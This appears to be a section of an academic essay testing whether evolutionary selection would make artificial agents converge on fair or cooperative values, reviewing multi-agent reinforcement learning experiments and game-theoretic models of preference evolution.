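Hughes and colleagues were aware of a version of this problem. They reject rewarding every agent for the group's total, an easy way to get cooperation, partly because it "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism" in individuals. They use their own reward to explain how individuals who dislike inequality can produce a cooperative group. They take that dislike for granted, which is reasonable for their purpose, but value convergence is a claim about where the dislike would come from.

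### What a built-in assumption can do

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar case since the 1990s. Brian Skyrms used evolutionary game theory, which models how successful behaviours become more common, to explain why people find equal shares fair. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) built their own version of the model and showed how much the result depended on one assumption.

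In the game, two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to more than the whole cake, both get nothing. Otherwise each gets what it demanded. Every agent inherits one of three demands: a third (modest), a half (fair) or two thirds (greedy). When agents meet at random, most starting mixtures lead to a population of fair agents. But a substantial share lead to a population that is half modest and half greedy, in which everyone averages a third of a cake. Fair agents that enter this population get half a cake with modest partners and nothing with greedy ones, so they average a quarter of a cake and die out.

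Skyrms then added *assortment*, a tendency of agents to meet their own type more often than chance would produce. With a correlation of 0.2, a rare type meets its own kind about a fifth of the time, and almost every starting mixture leads to fairness. Greedy agents now meet each other more often and gain nothing from those meetings, so their share of the modest and greedy population falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. Fair newcomers meet fewer greedy partners and sometimes meet each other. They spread because they average 0.35 of a cake, against 0.33 for everyone else.

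D'Arms and his co-authors asked why greedy agents would meet each other more often, since they get nothing when they do. If agents can influence whom they meet, fair agents will look for each other, greedy agents will avoid each other, and modest agents won't care. When only the fair agents sought their own kind, the modest and greedy outcome came back. By the same calculation, fair newcomers now average only 0.30. When greedy agents also avoided each other, equally successfully, the range of starting mixtures that led to the modest and greedy outcome grew by about 67 percent. Penalizing agents for being choosy enlarged that range by roughly another 13 percent.

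Defenders of the approach replied with more detailed models. Alexander (2000), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, gave the agents spatial locations and found that they converged on fairness more robustly than in either earlier model. Levy, in *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality*, describes a related model by Alexander and Skyrms in which 10,000 agents on a grid play against their neighbours and copy whichever neighbour did best. More than 99 percent of the simulated starting arrangements ended in equal shares. Agents that copy their neighbours end up next to agents like themselves, so the modellers did not have to build the assortment in.

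Levy accepts this as progress, but only in understanding the model. The new version still assumes that people adopt whichever norm has the highest payoff, whereas they also learn norms from parents and leaders, or conform to the majority. Levy argues that adding detail to a model can feel like explaining the world even when nobody has checked the assumptions that matter most. In *Models and Reality*, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) reach a similar conclusion about Skyrms's book. They want much more empirical work to connect the models with reality, though they do not object to idealisation.

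These criticisms apply more strongly to designed rewards. Fair agents could die out in Skyrms's model, whereas an agent in Cleanup could change its policy but not lose its guilt term, however few apples it collected. Levy's distinction also describes the work since 2018 well. Newer fairness rewards work even when payoffs are unequal or hidden, or when cleaning sometimes fails. This is progress in building cooperative agents, but it does not make agents more likely to acquire such rewards when nobody builds them in.

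### Does faster learning give selection a reason to favour fairness?

A defender of convergence might reply that the fairness term is itself useful. Hughes and colleagues call inequity aversion an "early warning system" for delayed damage. If agents with this warning learn sooner to avoid the damage, selection might favour them.

The reply works only if the agent with the fairness term collects the gain. In the orchard, the first agent to learn restraint gets 3 apples while the other four get 7 each, so an agent that learns faster starts losing sooner. Similarly, in Cleanup, an agent that learns to clean sooner benefits the agents that stay in the field. Competition between groups could still favour the term, but the defender needs evidence that groups compete and replace one another, and that this outweighs the advantage selfish agents have within each group.

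Restraint can also benefit the agent that shows it, for example when an agent harvests mostly from its own trees. But in that case, a selfish agent that was better at predicting next season's crop would do just as well. Selection would tend to favour foresight, and fairness would be only one of several ways to produce it.

The reply succeeds in at least one model. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell simulated agents that repeatedly bargain over a resource and learn from their partners' past demands. Pairs of agents that disliked inequality reached a stable division sooner than selfish pairs and wasted less on failed bargains. When the two types bargained with each other, those that disliked inequality earned more. Selection in this model acts on what each agent earns, so it favors the agents that disliked inequality. Torsell cautions that the population contained only two types and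 played only one kind of game, so the result shows only that a taste for fairness can spread.

### Are designers part of the selection?

One can also object that designers themselves face competition. Their companies compete to sell agents, and may lose customers if those agents ruin shared resources. If fairness rewards help sell agents, companies that use them will grow and others will adopt the same rewards. Selection would then have produced both the designers' choices and the fair agents.

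This could well happen, but it would not look like value convergence, because competition between companies favours whatever is profitable. A customer might want one agent to divide work fairly among its staff and another to bargain ruthlessly with its suppliers, and one company could sell both. Agents' values should then differ from job to job and change when customers want something else, whereas value convergence predicts that they become alike.

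If every company did choose fairness, the preferences that had converged would be those of companies or their customers. The agents would be alike because people had given them the same reward. Levy makes a related point about changes in norms that leaders impose, such as the near end of religious activity in the Soviet Union. These changes may follow success, but only the leaders' success. Similarly, a fairness reward could spread among agents even if it reduced their own earnings, as long as it increased their makers' profits.

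Designers have so far not agreed on one standard of fairness. Where they agree, they have often borrowed from each other or from Fehr and Schmidt, so their agreement is not independent evidence that fairness prevails. Finding out whether competition pushes companies toward fairness would require studying what companies build and what customers buy.

### What would a better test look like?

The most important change would be to let the envy and guilt weights evolve. Agents would pass them to their descendants with small random changes, and any weight could shrink to zero. The permitted range also matters. If the program allows guilt weights only between 0 and 1, random changes alone will eventually produce an average of about 0.5, so the population would look fair even without selection.

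Agents should therefore be able to reach spite as easily as guilt. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a negative guilt weight means that an agent enjoys being ahead. An agent with an envy weight of 0.3 and a guilt weight of −0.3 is competitive, because it gains 0.3 points for each unit of its average lead over the others and loses 0.3 for each unit by which it trails them on average. Agents should also be able to reach other preferences. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) lists several that people may have, including a wish to help whoever has least, to raise the group's total or to do better than others.

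Leaving out an alternative can change the conclusion. In one economic model, altruism was stable when each agent's effort helped the other. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, later authors extended the model to efforts that harm the other agent and could then explain stable spite. Barrett and colleagues found a similar omission in Skyrms's cake game. Skyrms considered only agents with a fixed demand, but agents that switch at random between demanding a third and two thirds of the cake can also form a stable population.

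Fitness should depend only on an agent's own success, because using the group's harvest would favour cooperation in advance. The rules for who meets whom also need scrutiny, since a correlation of 0.2 was enough to decide the outcome in Skyrms's model. An experimenter could run the test with random meetings, with assortment, and with agents that choose their own partners, and report all three results.

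The populations should also start with different dispositions, some selfish, some guilty, some spiteful and some mixed. A population that starts out fair and stays fair shows only that fairness can last. The cake game has two stable outcomes, so an experimenter who began every run near one of them could easily miss the other.

Finally, the test needs several games. D'Arms and his co-authors require an evolutionary explanation to be *representative*, meaning that the modeled situation came up often enough in real life to matter, *robust*, meaning that the result survives changes in the starting conditions, and *flexible*, meaning that it does not depend on one particular mechanism. *Explaining the social contract* (2001) finds that evolutionary models are often highly sensitive to the process they simulate, and proposes to get robust results by simulating the population structures in which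 human ancestors lived. For artificial agents, the counterpart would be the conditions in which people will train and use them.

Experiments would need to combine games as well as run them separately, because combining games can change which behaviour evolves. Zollman (2008), in *Explaining fairness in complex environments*, combined the cake game with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Fair behaviour was more likely to evolve in the combined game than in either game alone. Other combinations might have the opposite effect. If agents evolve guilt in one set of games and spite in another, their values depend on the games they play. A defender of convergence would then have to show that advanced agents will mostly face the games that favour fairness.

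## What happens when the social reward is evolved instead of written?

Years before Hughes and colleagues chose their weights by hand, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* how a reward could arise without a designer. They started from animals, which probably enjoy play and exploration because these activities helped their ancestors reproduce. Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, so Singh and colleagues added a second, slower search for the reward itself.

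### The best reward for a limited learner

The search starts with an agent that learns in a fixed way and a set of reward functions it could have. The program gives the agent one of these, places it in a randomly chosen environment and lets it learn for a whole lifetime. A separate fitness function, F, then scores the history of that lifetime, h, for example by counting the agent's meals. The program repeats this in many environments and averages the scores. The *optimal reward*, r*, is the one with the highest average:

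r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of available reward functions, and E is the average over environments and over chance events in the agent's life. The agent learns only from r and never observes F.

In the experiments, the optimal reward did much better than using fitness itself as the reward. If fitness counts meals, for instance, using it as the reward means rewarding the agent for each meal. The optimal reward can never do worse than this, because fitness is one of the candidate rewards.

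In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 on each step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 points, but with a much larger one the agent spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too little.

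A second experiment put the food in boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat the food before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 points just after it opened a box and −0.05 at most other times, so the agent practised on empty boxes and was ready when the food appeared.

A year later, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, added a case with a far larger gap. A simulated bird moves among three short corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor, where the bird can't see it until it arrives. The bird plans with a faulty model that predicts worms wherever the bird has found them before.

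| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The best reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not done recently in the same place. This kept the bird searching every corridor.

Rewards like these compensate for an agent's limitations. The bird cannot see far and has a bad model, and the agent with the boxes has a short life. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with enough time, a stable environment and a suitable learning method could learn the fittest behaviour from a reward for fitness alone.

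Fairness could evolve for the same reason, by helping agents that cannot foresee the damage they do to a shared resource. But value convergence is a claim about very capable agents, which need less of this help. The agents in these experiments also lived alone, so each got the full benefit of its penalty for thirst or reward for exploring. In Cleanup, other agents would get most of the benefit of an agent's reward for cleaning.

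### Evolving a social reward in Cleanup and Harvest

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) applied the same kind of two-level search to Cleanup and Harvest. Several of the researchers had worked on the envy and guilt reward the year before. They replaced its formula with a small neural network, the *reward network*, and evolved the network's weights.

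The reward network takes in the recent rewards of all five players, as running totals that fade by 2.5 percent per step. It combines them into a single number, which the program adds to the agent's extrinsic reward. With only 14 adjustable numbers, the network can make other agents' success rewarding, unpleasant or irrelevant to an agent.

The program drew agents five at a time from a population of 50 to play games of 1,000 steps, during which each agent learned a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Evolution worked more slowly, since the program gave agents about 4 million steps of play before comparing them, so that each reward had time to affect behaviour. An agent's fitness was a moving average of the apples it collected minus its losses from fines. The program replaced less successful agents with slightly altered copies of more successful ones, and the copies inherited learned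 policies as well as reward networks.

Wang and colleagues varied which agents had a reward network and who played with whom. The table gives the total reward of all five players.

| Reward network | Who plays together | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random players | About 0 | About 400 |
| One for each agent | Random players | About 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| None | Players with similar cooperation scores | About 0 | About 400 |
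| One for each agent | Players with similar cooperation scores | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five players | Random players | About equal to the hand-written reward | About equal to the hand-written reward |

A total of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets when everyone takes apples as fast as possible.

The second row comes closest to the test proposed earlier for value convergence. Each agent's own earnings determined whether its reward network spread, and the network could become kind, spiteful or indifferent. Kind networks did not become common in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues say that reward networks tied to single agents tend to evolve selfishly, as evolutionary theory predicts when partners meet at random. An agent whose reward network leads it to clean the river feeds four others, who then earn more than it does and pass on more copies of their own networks.

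This result is limited evidence against the idea that competition alone makes agents cooperative. The agents were simple, there were only two games, and agents could not recognise each other from one game to the next, so none could benefit from a good reputation.

In the third and fourth rows, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put agents of similar rank in the same game. This made no difference without reward networks, because the agents still had no reason to clean. With reward networks, an agent that cleaned got partners who cleaned too, and cooperation spread.

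The last condition splits each agent into a policy and a reward network, which evolve in separate populations. For each game, the program draws five policies and gives them all the same reward network. It still selects policies by what each agent earns, but it selects reward networks by what all five agents earn together.

The invented orchard shows why this works. Selfishness spread there because one agent could strip its trees while four others left fruit. If all five must have the same reward, this mixed group never forms. A reward that makes everyone leave fruit produces 55 apples, and one that makes everyone strip their trees produces 25, so selection favours leaving fruit.

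Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which the shared network used the rewards each player expected instead of those it had recently received. These groups did better than agents without a reward network but usually worse than groups that used past rewards, and their results were less stable. This is probably because the agents first had to learn to predict their rewards well.

### How design moved into the selection rule

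Wang and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid writing a reward, and nobody wrote the one that evolved in the shared condition. But where cooperation evolved, they had made other design choices that favoured it, including the rule for selecting rewards.

The clearest case is the shared reward network, whose fitness is the group's total. Hughes and colleagues had declined to reward agents for that total. Agents in the shared condition are not rewarded for it either, but evolution eliminates any reward network that fails to increase it.

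In the matching conditions, the designers had to define cooperation. In Cleanup, they measured it by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, they measured it by how far an agent's earnings fell below the group's average, so an agent that was simply bad at finding apples would also have counted as cooperative. The program calculated these scores, so agents could not fake them.

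The designers also chose the reward network's inputs. The network received only accurate figures for other agents' earnings, so an agent could evolve to care about those earnings but not about clean water or about leaving some apples to grow.

These choices favoured cooperation, but not necessarily fairness, because a group's total is the same however the players divide it. In Harvest, groups with a shared network that used past rewards divided their earnings very equally. In Cleanup, earnings were generally less equal, even in groups with high totals. Wang and colleagues note that equality is not necessarily the best outcome in Cleanup, where an agent that cleans has less time to eat.

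Wang and colleagues reply that nature has similar arrangements. Slime moulds normally live as single cells but sometimes join to build a stalk that spreads their spores. Bacteria can pick up genes for cooperation from their neighbours. Among humans, a shared reward network might represent a cultural norm, whose success depends on the groups that follow it, not on any one member. They also cite evidence that some organisms choose partners by recognisable signs of cooperation, though they don't think this explains cooperation in every species.

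These parallels make the selection rule less arbitrary, and the shared condition may well be a useful model of how some human norms spread. But the experiment makes cooperation easier than it would be in a human group, because all five players in a game always have the same reward network and cannot drop it. A person can break a norm and still benefit when others keep it. Applying the argument to advanced artificial agents would require a reason to expect that they will compete in groups whose members cannot abandon the group's values.

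### Different games produced different preferences

Different reward networks evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the network's two internal units ended up with almost no influence. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a simple preference for others getting rewards was enough. In Harvest, both units kept a strong influence, in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there needed a more complicated preference to keep others from taking too many apples.

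This is evidence against a single end point for social values. The learning method, the kind of network and the selection rule were the same, and only the game differed. The hand-written reward had shown a similar split, with guilt working best in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

A defender of convergence could reply that both networks served one value, the success of the group, in different circumstances. This is partly right. The experiments with thirst and worms show that limited learners may need different rewards to achieve the same kind of fitness, and more capable agents might do well in both games with a reward only for the group's total. But the experimenters chose the group's total as the measure of fitness. If they had chosen each agent's own earnings instead, then by the same reasoning, more capable agents would come to care only about their own earnings. On this account, agents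 would converge on whatever they are selected for, which need not be fair.

### Training with a mixture of preferences

Designers can also supply a range of social preferences without choosing one or letting them compete. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020), at OpenAI, trained agents whose preferences changed with every game. At the start of each game, the program randomly divided the agents into groups and randomly set how much each agent would share in the rewards of others in its group. Some agents were alone in their group and shared in no one else's rewards. Each agent got only a noisy estimate of who shared rewards with whom, and some agents' estimates were noisier than others'.

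Baker then tested the agents with all sharing turned off and told them so. Each agent was now playing only for its own reward.

The noise is meant to keep an agent from knowing whether its partner is a friend, so that it has to watch what the partner does. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with purely selfish rewards always defected. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other, and defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a three-player version, they were also more likely to defect against a program they had only seen defect against someone else.

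This required unequal information. When every agent got the same noisy estimates, the agents learned to defect. When group members shared rewards almost equally and knew it for certain, they never learned to reciprocate. But in Cleanup and Harvest, with or without the noise, agents achieved group totals similar to those of earlier methods.

Agents can therefore cooperate when they have no social reward, if they trained among agents that had one. People still supplied those rewards. In the main experiments, agents could be indifferent to others or share in their gains, but could never benefit from their losses. Baker later found that adding hostile preferences made reputation emerge more reliably. The program also drew new preferences for each game, so none could spread or die out, and the experiment did not test whether selection would preserve such a mixture.

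The agents' cooperation was not always fair, either. In a survival game, three agents competed for food that could support only two. In some versions, a single agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in a round, because the other two had formed a team and mostly kept the third away from the food.

### What recent experiments select for

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use the language of evolution, but they differ in what they select, and one does not select anything.

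In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) give each agent a string of artificial genes. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus the other agents' payoffs, each multiplied by the fraction of genes the two agents share. If two agents share three of four genes, each counts the other's payoff at 75 percent.

In their prisoner's dilemmas, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. Agents that could recognise their partners learned to cooperate when the fraction of genes they shared was greater than c/b. This matches Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict when altruism between relatives can spread. However, the reward formula already implies the rule, because cooperating adds the shared fraction of b to an agent's reward and subtracts c. The genes never changed in these experiments, so the social reward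 was designed, with weights taken from biology.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved written rules for agents that run on a language model. Six agents in two teams gathered materials for team projects, and every ten turns the program eliminated the agent that had contributed least. A language model proposed new sets of rules, and the search favoured those with the highest score:

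0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

The best rules told agents to deliver materials immediately and not to attack unless attacked. They scored 0.556 out of a possible 0.6, compared with 0.249 for rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative norms can be discovered instead of prescribed. Their search did find, surprisingly, that agents did better when they almost stopped sending messages. But the score subtracted points for conflict and gave its largest weight to completing the teams' projects, so people had decided in advance that peaceful, productive groups should win.

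In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) then tested how changing incentives affects evolved rules. In one game, players put tokens into a common pool, which the program multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. The fitness formula was the same as before, but with free-riding within a team in place of conflict. The evolved rules required agents to contribute all their tokens and to punish anyone who did not.

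When Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, every contributed token lost a quarter of its value, but agents under the evolved rules were still instructed to contribute. They scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for agents without written rules and 0.536 for agents that voted on their own rules while playing. The evolved rules had produced the highest score of the three at the original multiplier and now produced the lowest. They suited one set of incentives and included nothing about why contributing had been worthwhile.

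*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agent's users do the selecting. The agent chooses between two objectives, and its copies inherit a probability, f, of choosing the first. Users reward the first choice with probability p and otherwise reward the second. All copies face the same situation at once, so if they all make the unrewarded choice, the line dies out.

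Suppose that each rewarded copy leaves the same number of descendants and the others leave none. The line's long-run growth then depends on

p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p, so selection favours agents that divide their choices in the same proportion as users divide their rewards. If one group of users rewards the first objective 90 percent of the time and another group 40 percent of the time, their agents will evolve different trade-offs. The agents' values would become similar only if the users' demands did.

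A selection rule can also favour variety. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) had language models write reward functions as code. A reward function survived if the agent trained on it scored higher on it than every other agent in the population and higher than random behaviour. Selection did not depend on any outside task.

The resulting agents behaved in more varied ways than those from two simpler methods. This is weak evidence against convergence because the method favored variety, just as cooperation is weak evidence for convergence when a group fitness favors it. The rule protects any goal that has its own specialist, and one of the language models used measures of diversity to decide which goals to try next. The agents also acted alone, so the experiment did not test social preferences.

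*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates prey and predators without scoring them. Both gain energy by eating and use it up by moving and staying alive. They die if they run out, and they are more likely to reproduce when they have plenty. Newborns inherit their parent's reward weights with random changes but learn their behaviour from scratch. One weight determines whether prey find it rewarding or unpleasant to see other prey nearby, and it starts close to zero.

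In most of the five runs under standard conditions, prey evolved to find each other's company rewarding. But in one run, the population split into two main lineages. Prey in the first stayed in groups and did less to avoid predators, while prey in the second were more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The two lineages coexisted for millions of steps, and the second eventually became larger.

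The environment also affected which preference evolved. When predators could catch prey more easily, prey evolved a stronger liking for company. When food was scarcer, more of them evolved to dislike company. In a world with stationary pits instead of predators, the agents consistently evolved to dislike company.

Kanagawa and Doya still designed the environment, and tuned the energy costs and birth rates so that both species could survive. But they didn't reward cooperation or select groups for it, so their result is stronger evidence against a single end point than the difference between Cleanup and Harvest. It is evidence about sociability rather than fairness, because the prey's rewards didn't depend on how much other prey had eaten.

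The predators may have evolved something closer to restraint. When they had large mouths, which made hunting easier, they often evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this may have helped keep them from eating too many of their prey. In one run, predators with a strong reward for eating died out after the prey population collapsed. Kanagawa and Doya left that run out of their main comparison, which therefore covered only populations that had avoided such a collapse. This could be a form of selection between groups that nobody designed. Predators with large mouths may also have caught enough prey by accident that they did not need a reward for eating.

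## Which preferences does selection favour when it is free to choose?

Simulations like Kanagawa and Doya's show where particular populations ended up, but imperfect learning, chance and the layout of the world affect the result along with selection. Economists have studied the same problem in models simple enough to solve on paper. Their method, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992, is the *indirect evolutionary approach*. It works as a loop:

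1. Each agent has a type, which determines how much it likes each possible outcome. It might be selfish, altruistic, envious or spiteful.
2. Agents meet in pairs and play a game. In some models they can see each other's types, and in others they cannot.
3. Each agent picks the action that leads to the outcome it likes best, given what its partner does. The pair ends up at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither agent can get an outcome it likes better by changing only its own action.
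4. The model records each agent's *material payoff*, which is what the agent actually earned, and ignores how much the agent liked it.
5. Types that earned more become more common, and the loop starts again.

A type is *evolutionarily stable* if, when nearly everyone has it, rare newcomers of any other type earn less.

The agents in these models choose perfectly, so if an unselfish preference spreads among them, the reason can't be that it makes up for their limitations, as the rewards in the experiments with thirst and worms did. These models therefore bear more directly on claims about very capable agents.

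### Guilty and selfish agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two cooperators who meet earn 3 each, and two defectors who meet earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. A selfish agent always defects, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

A guilty agent has a guilt weight of 0.5 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula and no envy. If it defects against a cooperator, it earns 5 but is 5 points ahead, so it values the outcome at only 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. It would rather cooperate and get 3. Against a defector it still defects, since cooperating would leave it with 0 instead of 1.

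If types are visible, two guilty agents can cooperate and earn 3 each. A guilty agent defects against a selfish one, and both earn 1. Let p be the share of guilty agents in a population that meets at random. A guilty agent earns 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2p. A selfish agent always earns 1. Guilty agents therefore earn more at any share above zero, and they take over. This assumes that two guilty agents cooperate. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium for them, and if they played it, they would earn no more than selfish agents.

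If types are hidden, a guilty agent has to treat every partner alike. When other guilty agents cooperate, cooperating is worth 3p to it on average, where p is the probability that its partner is guilty. Defecting is worth 2.5 against a guilty partner and 1 against a selfish one, which averages 1 + 1.5p. Cooperating is at least as good only if p is 2/3 or more. While p stays that high, guilty agents earn 3p on average, and selfish agents earn 5 from guilty partners and 1 from each other, which averages 1 + 4p.

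| Share of guilty agents | Visible types: guilty earn | Visible types: selfish earn | Hidden types: guilty earn | Hidden types: selfish earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With hidden types, the share of guilty agents falls until it reaches 2/3. Cooperation then stops and everyone earns 1. Selection no longer works against guilt, because guilt no longer affects what anyone does. Up to two thirds of the population may go on disliking being ahead, but the population behaves just as a purely selfish one would.

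Selection doesn't fully determine the agents' values when they can see each other's types, either. Any guilt weight above 0.4 makes cooperation the best reply to cooperation, so agents with weights of 0.5 and 0.9 behave alike and earn the same payoff. Selection removes the selfish agents, but chance determines how strong the remaining agents' guilt is.

Kinder preferences can do worse. An altruist that values its partner's payoff 70 percent as much as its own cooperates with defectors as well as cooperators, because giving a defector 5 points is worth 3.5 to it and mutual defection is worth only 1.7. Selfish agents therefore earn more than these altruists even when everyone's type is visible. The guilty agent avoids exploitation because its guilt disappears when its partner defects.

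### How much agents can see

The failure of guilt under hidden types is one case of a general result. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) study populations divided into many subgroups, whose members interact without knowing each other's preferences. They prove that selfish preferences are locally stable in essentially any standard environment of this kind, so a nearly selfish population returns to selfishness. In many environments selfishness is also globally stable, so populations reach it from other starting points too. But when agents can see each other's preferences, plausible concerns about others' payoffs can displace selfishness.

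Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) considered a much larger set of preferences, including every possible way of ranking a game's outcomes. As Wang and Wu (2023) explain in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, the three found that only efficient outcomes can be stable when preferences are perfectly visible. When preferences are completely hidden, stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria of the material game, meaning that agents act as if they cared only about their own earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, respectively.

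Selection favours efficiency because of a strategy that biologists and economists call the *secret handshake*. Suppose everyone defects. A newcomer that defects against residents but cooperates with other newcomers earns as much as the residents when it meets them, and more when it meets its own type. Newcomers can invade any inefficient population in this way.

This theorem restricts what visible agents do but implies very little about what they want, so it doesn't prove that they converge on cooperative values. In the standard version of the argument, the invader is indifferent between all outcomes. Any action is therefore a best reply for it, and it can match the residents in one meeting and cooperate in the next. A population of guilty agents would satisfy the theorem, and so would a population of indifferent agents that happen to cooperate.

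Real agents will usually have only partial information about each other's types. Suppose that types are visible in one meeting in ten and that guilty agents are rare. Guilty agents cooperate when they recognise each other and defect against partners they can't identify. On average they earn 1 + 0.2p, still more than the 1 that selfish agents earn, so guilt spreads, though ten times more slowly than when types are always visible. If guilty agents become common enough to start trusting strangers, selfish agents can exploit that trust and recover. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, note that partly visible preferences can leave a population with no stable outcome, because efficiency and Nash equilibrium conflict.

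Occasional certain knowledge of a partner's preferences can start an invasion, but weak signals can't, even when they are constant. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when a signal about a partner's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often agents receive the signal. (An equilibrium is strict if any agent that changed its action would be worse off.) In the prisoner's dilemma, if 1 percent of agents are guilty, and guilty agents are twice as likely as others to give off some signal, an agent that sees the signal can conclude only that its partner has a 2 percent chance of being guilty. It needs a 67 percent chance before it will cooperate.

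The argument from the first section, in which an AI rewrites its goals and lets a partner inspect them, therefore requires that agents can at least sometimes read each other's goals reliably, not just guess at them.

### When agents tend to meet their own type

Hidden preferences lead to selfishness only when agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, keep preferences hidden but allow assortment. They measure assortment by σ, the probability that a rare newcomer meets another of its own type. With random meetings, σ is 0. If children inherit their preferences from one parent or the other, σ is 1/2 between siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings.

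Write π(x, y) for the material payoff to an agent that plays x against a partner that plays y. Alger and Weibull find that selection favours agents that maximise

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. Alger and Weibull compare this second term to Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could will everyone to follow. They call κ the degree of morality and an agent with these preferences *homo moralis*. The stable degree of morality equals σ.

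The match between κ and σ follows from what a newcomer can earn. Suppose residents play y and a rare newcomer plays x. The newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − σ, earning π(x, y), and meets its own type with probability σ, earning π(x, x). Its average payoff is the formula above with κ = σ. If the residents' action maximises this quantity, a newcomer that does anything else earns less. The proof requires that homo moralis have a single best reply to its own equilibrium action, and it covers only newcomers that behave differently from the residents.

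In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents with a degree of morality up to 1/4 always defect, and agents with a degree of 2/3 or more always cooperate. Agents in between cooperate some of the time. Siblings, with σ at 1/2, would cooperate with probability 2/3. Selfish agents can therefore survive some assortment in this game, because the moral agents also defect when σ is below 1/4.

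Assortment can have ordinary causes. Alger and Weibull describe business students who form partnerships in pairs. If a teacher's new ethics course influences 40 students in a class of 100, and students choose a classmate as their partner half the time, σ is about 0.2. In *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013), migration between generations determines whether selection favours selfish or other-regarding preferences. This fits Alger and Weibull's account, because offspring that stay near their parents tend to interact with agents that inherited the same preferences.

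Moral agents can look fair without valuing equal shares. Suppose two agents are equally likely to be rich or poor. The rich one gets 10 units of wealth, the poor one gets 2, and the rich one may give some to the other. If an agent's fitness rises with the logarithm of its wealth, a rich agent with a degree of morality of 0.2 or less gives nothing. At 0.5 it gives 2 units. At 1 it gives 4, which leaves both agents with 6. Alger and Weibull point out that the ultimate reason for the gift is that sharing insures against being poor. An agent may still experience the motive as a concern for fairness.

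This result is mixed evidence for value convergence. It shows that selection pushes hidden preferences toward a particular moral outlook in a large class of games. But how moral the agents become depends on who meets whom, and the same agent can have several degrees of morality at once. People who deal with relatives at home and strangers in a market would evolve to be quite moral with the relatives and selfish with the strangers. If agents can see which group a partner comes from, and new preferences arise within one group at a time, the model predicts some morality toward members of one's own group and none toward outsiders.

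It is also doubtful that selection favours morality over altruism. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an ordinary altruist that gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own cooperates with probability 2/3, as does homo moralis when κ is 1/2. Alger and Weibull stress that the two preferences can produce very different behaviour in other games. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) looked for a game in which moral agents and altruists behave differently and the moral agents win, and they argue that there isn't one.

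In the first example, the agents have no equilibrium, so their payoffs are undefined. Homo moralis still counts as stable, because stability requires it to beat newcomers in every equilibrium and there are none. To fix this, Akdeniz and colleagues let agents choose at random between actions. One way of doing this makes moral agents behave differently from altruists, but altruists can then invade. Another protects moral agents from invasion, but every equilibrium between them is then also an equilibrium between altruists. The same trade-off arises when the two partners can take different roles.

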